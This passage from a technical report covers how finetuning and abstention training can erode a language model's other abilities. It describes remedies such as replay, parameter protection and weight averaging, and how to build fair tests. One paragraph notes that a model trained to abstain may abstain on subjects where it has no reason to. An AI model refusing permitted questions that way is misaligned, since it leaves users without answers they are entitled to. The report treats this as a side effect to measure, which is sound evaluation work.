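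For someone who asks a question once, a higher pass@1 is worth more than a higher pass@1024. But some reliability methods depend on variety in a model's answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a check in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. If the two answers agree 20% of the time on questions the model gets wrong, the check catches 80% of those errors. If training raises that agreement to 90%, the check catches only 10%.

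### Protecting other abilities

Replay, which mixes earlier data into the new training, addresses the gap in premise 3. InstructGPT's pretraining mix was an early example. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) compared ways of using such data in supervised finetuning and found the least forgetting with a KL penalty computed on the replayed data. Ordinary training on the replayed text was only slightly worse. Text the model had generated also worked, which helps developers who don't have the original data.

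Replay can target particular weaknesses. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes a method that returns to training problems the model once solved reliably but now fails more often. Developers can also mix in general tasks with their own rewards, but must then decide how much weight to give each task. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) describes a method that adjusts these weights during training. It reports that open reasoning models had become worse at perception and faithfulness, and that the method preserved general abilities in 3B and 7B vision-language models while improving their reasoning.

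Instead of replaying data, Luo and colleagues mark the parameters that moved most after each task and penalise further changes to them. The 4B model's average on the outside benchmarks rose from 59.5% to 64.3%. On the five training tasks it finished at 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the same training without protection. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen parameters gave only 56.2%, so the choice of parameters matters a great deal.

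Weight averaging is simpler still. A developer takes the model from before training and the model from after it, and averages each parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Varying α between 0 and 1 gives a range of models without further training. Lin and colleagues reported in 2023 that this gave a better tradeoff between RLHF's benefits and forgetting than the other methods they compared. For a model trained to abstain, the developer would need to measure coverage and error rate at each α, because averaging the parameters may not average the behaviour.

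### What a fair test needs

A developer who uses a benchmark to decide when to stop training can't also treat it as independent evidence that the model lost nothing. Joshi and colleagues split most of their benchmarks in two, choosing settings on one part and reporting results on the other. The choice of settings should also take old abilities into account. When they chose settings for supervised training on chemistry by the chemistry score alone, they gained 2.2 points on chemistry but lost a further 7.1 on older abilities. A few benchmarks may be enough for this, since three, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, led to the same choices as all nine.

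For reliability training, the test should also measure forced accuracy and coverage on the untargeted benchmarks, since a model that has learned to abstain may abstain in subjects where it has no reason to. It should include free-form tasks, where Joshi and colleagues saw most of the damage, and measure pass@k if anyone will sample the model repeatedly.

Differences of a point or two mean little without several seeds. In Joshi and colleagues' three GRPO runs with Llama 8B on MMLU, the gain had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the average of the three is uncertain by more than 2 points. In the RLEC study by He and colleagues, each model was trained only once, so a half-point difference in forced accuracy is reassuring but imprecise.

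Larger models also need testing. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning in language models of only 3 billion parameters. At 7 and 14 billion, they repeated only their supervised runs on chemistry, which showed the same tradeoff. *Retaining by Doing* used models of at most 8 billion. Joshi and colleagues went up to 14 billion and still saw severe forgetting with badly chosen settings, but at that size they compared supervised finetuning with self-distillation, not reinforcement learning.
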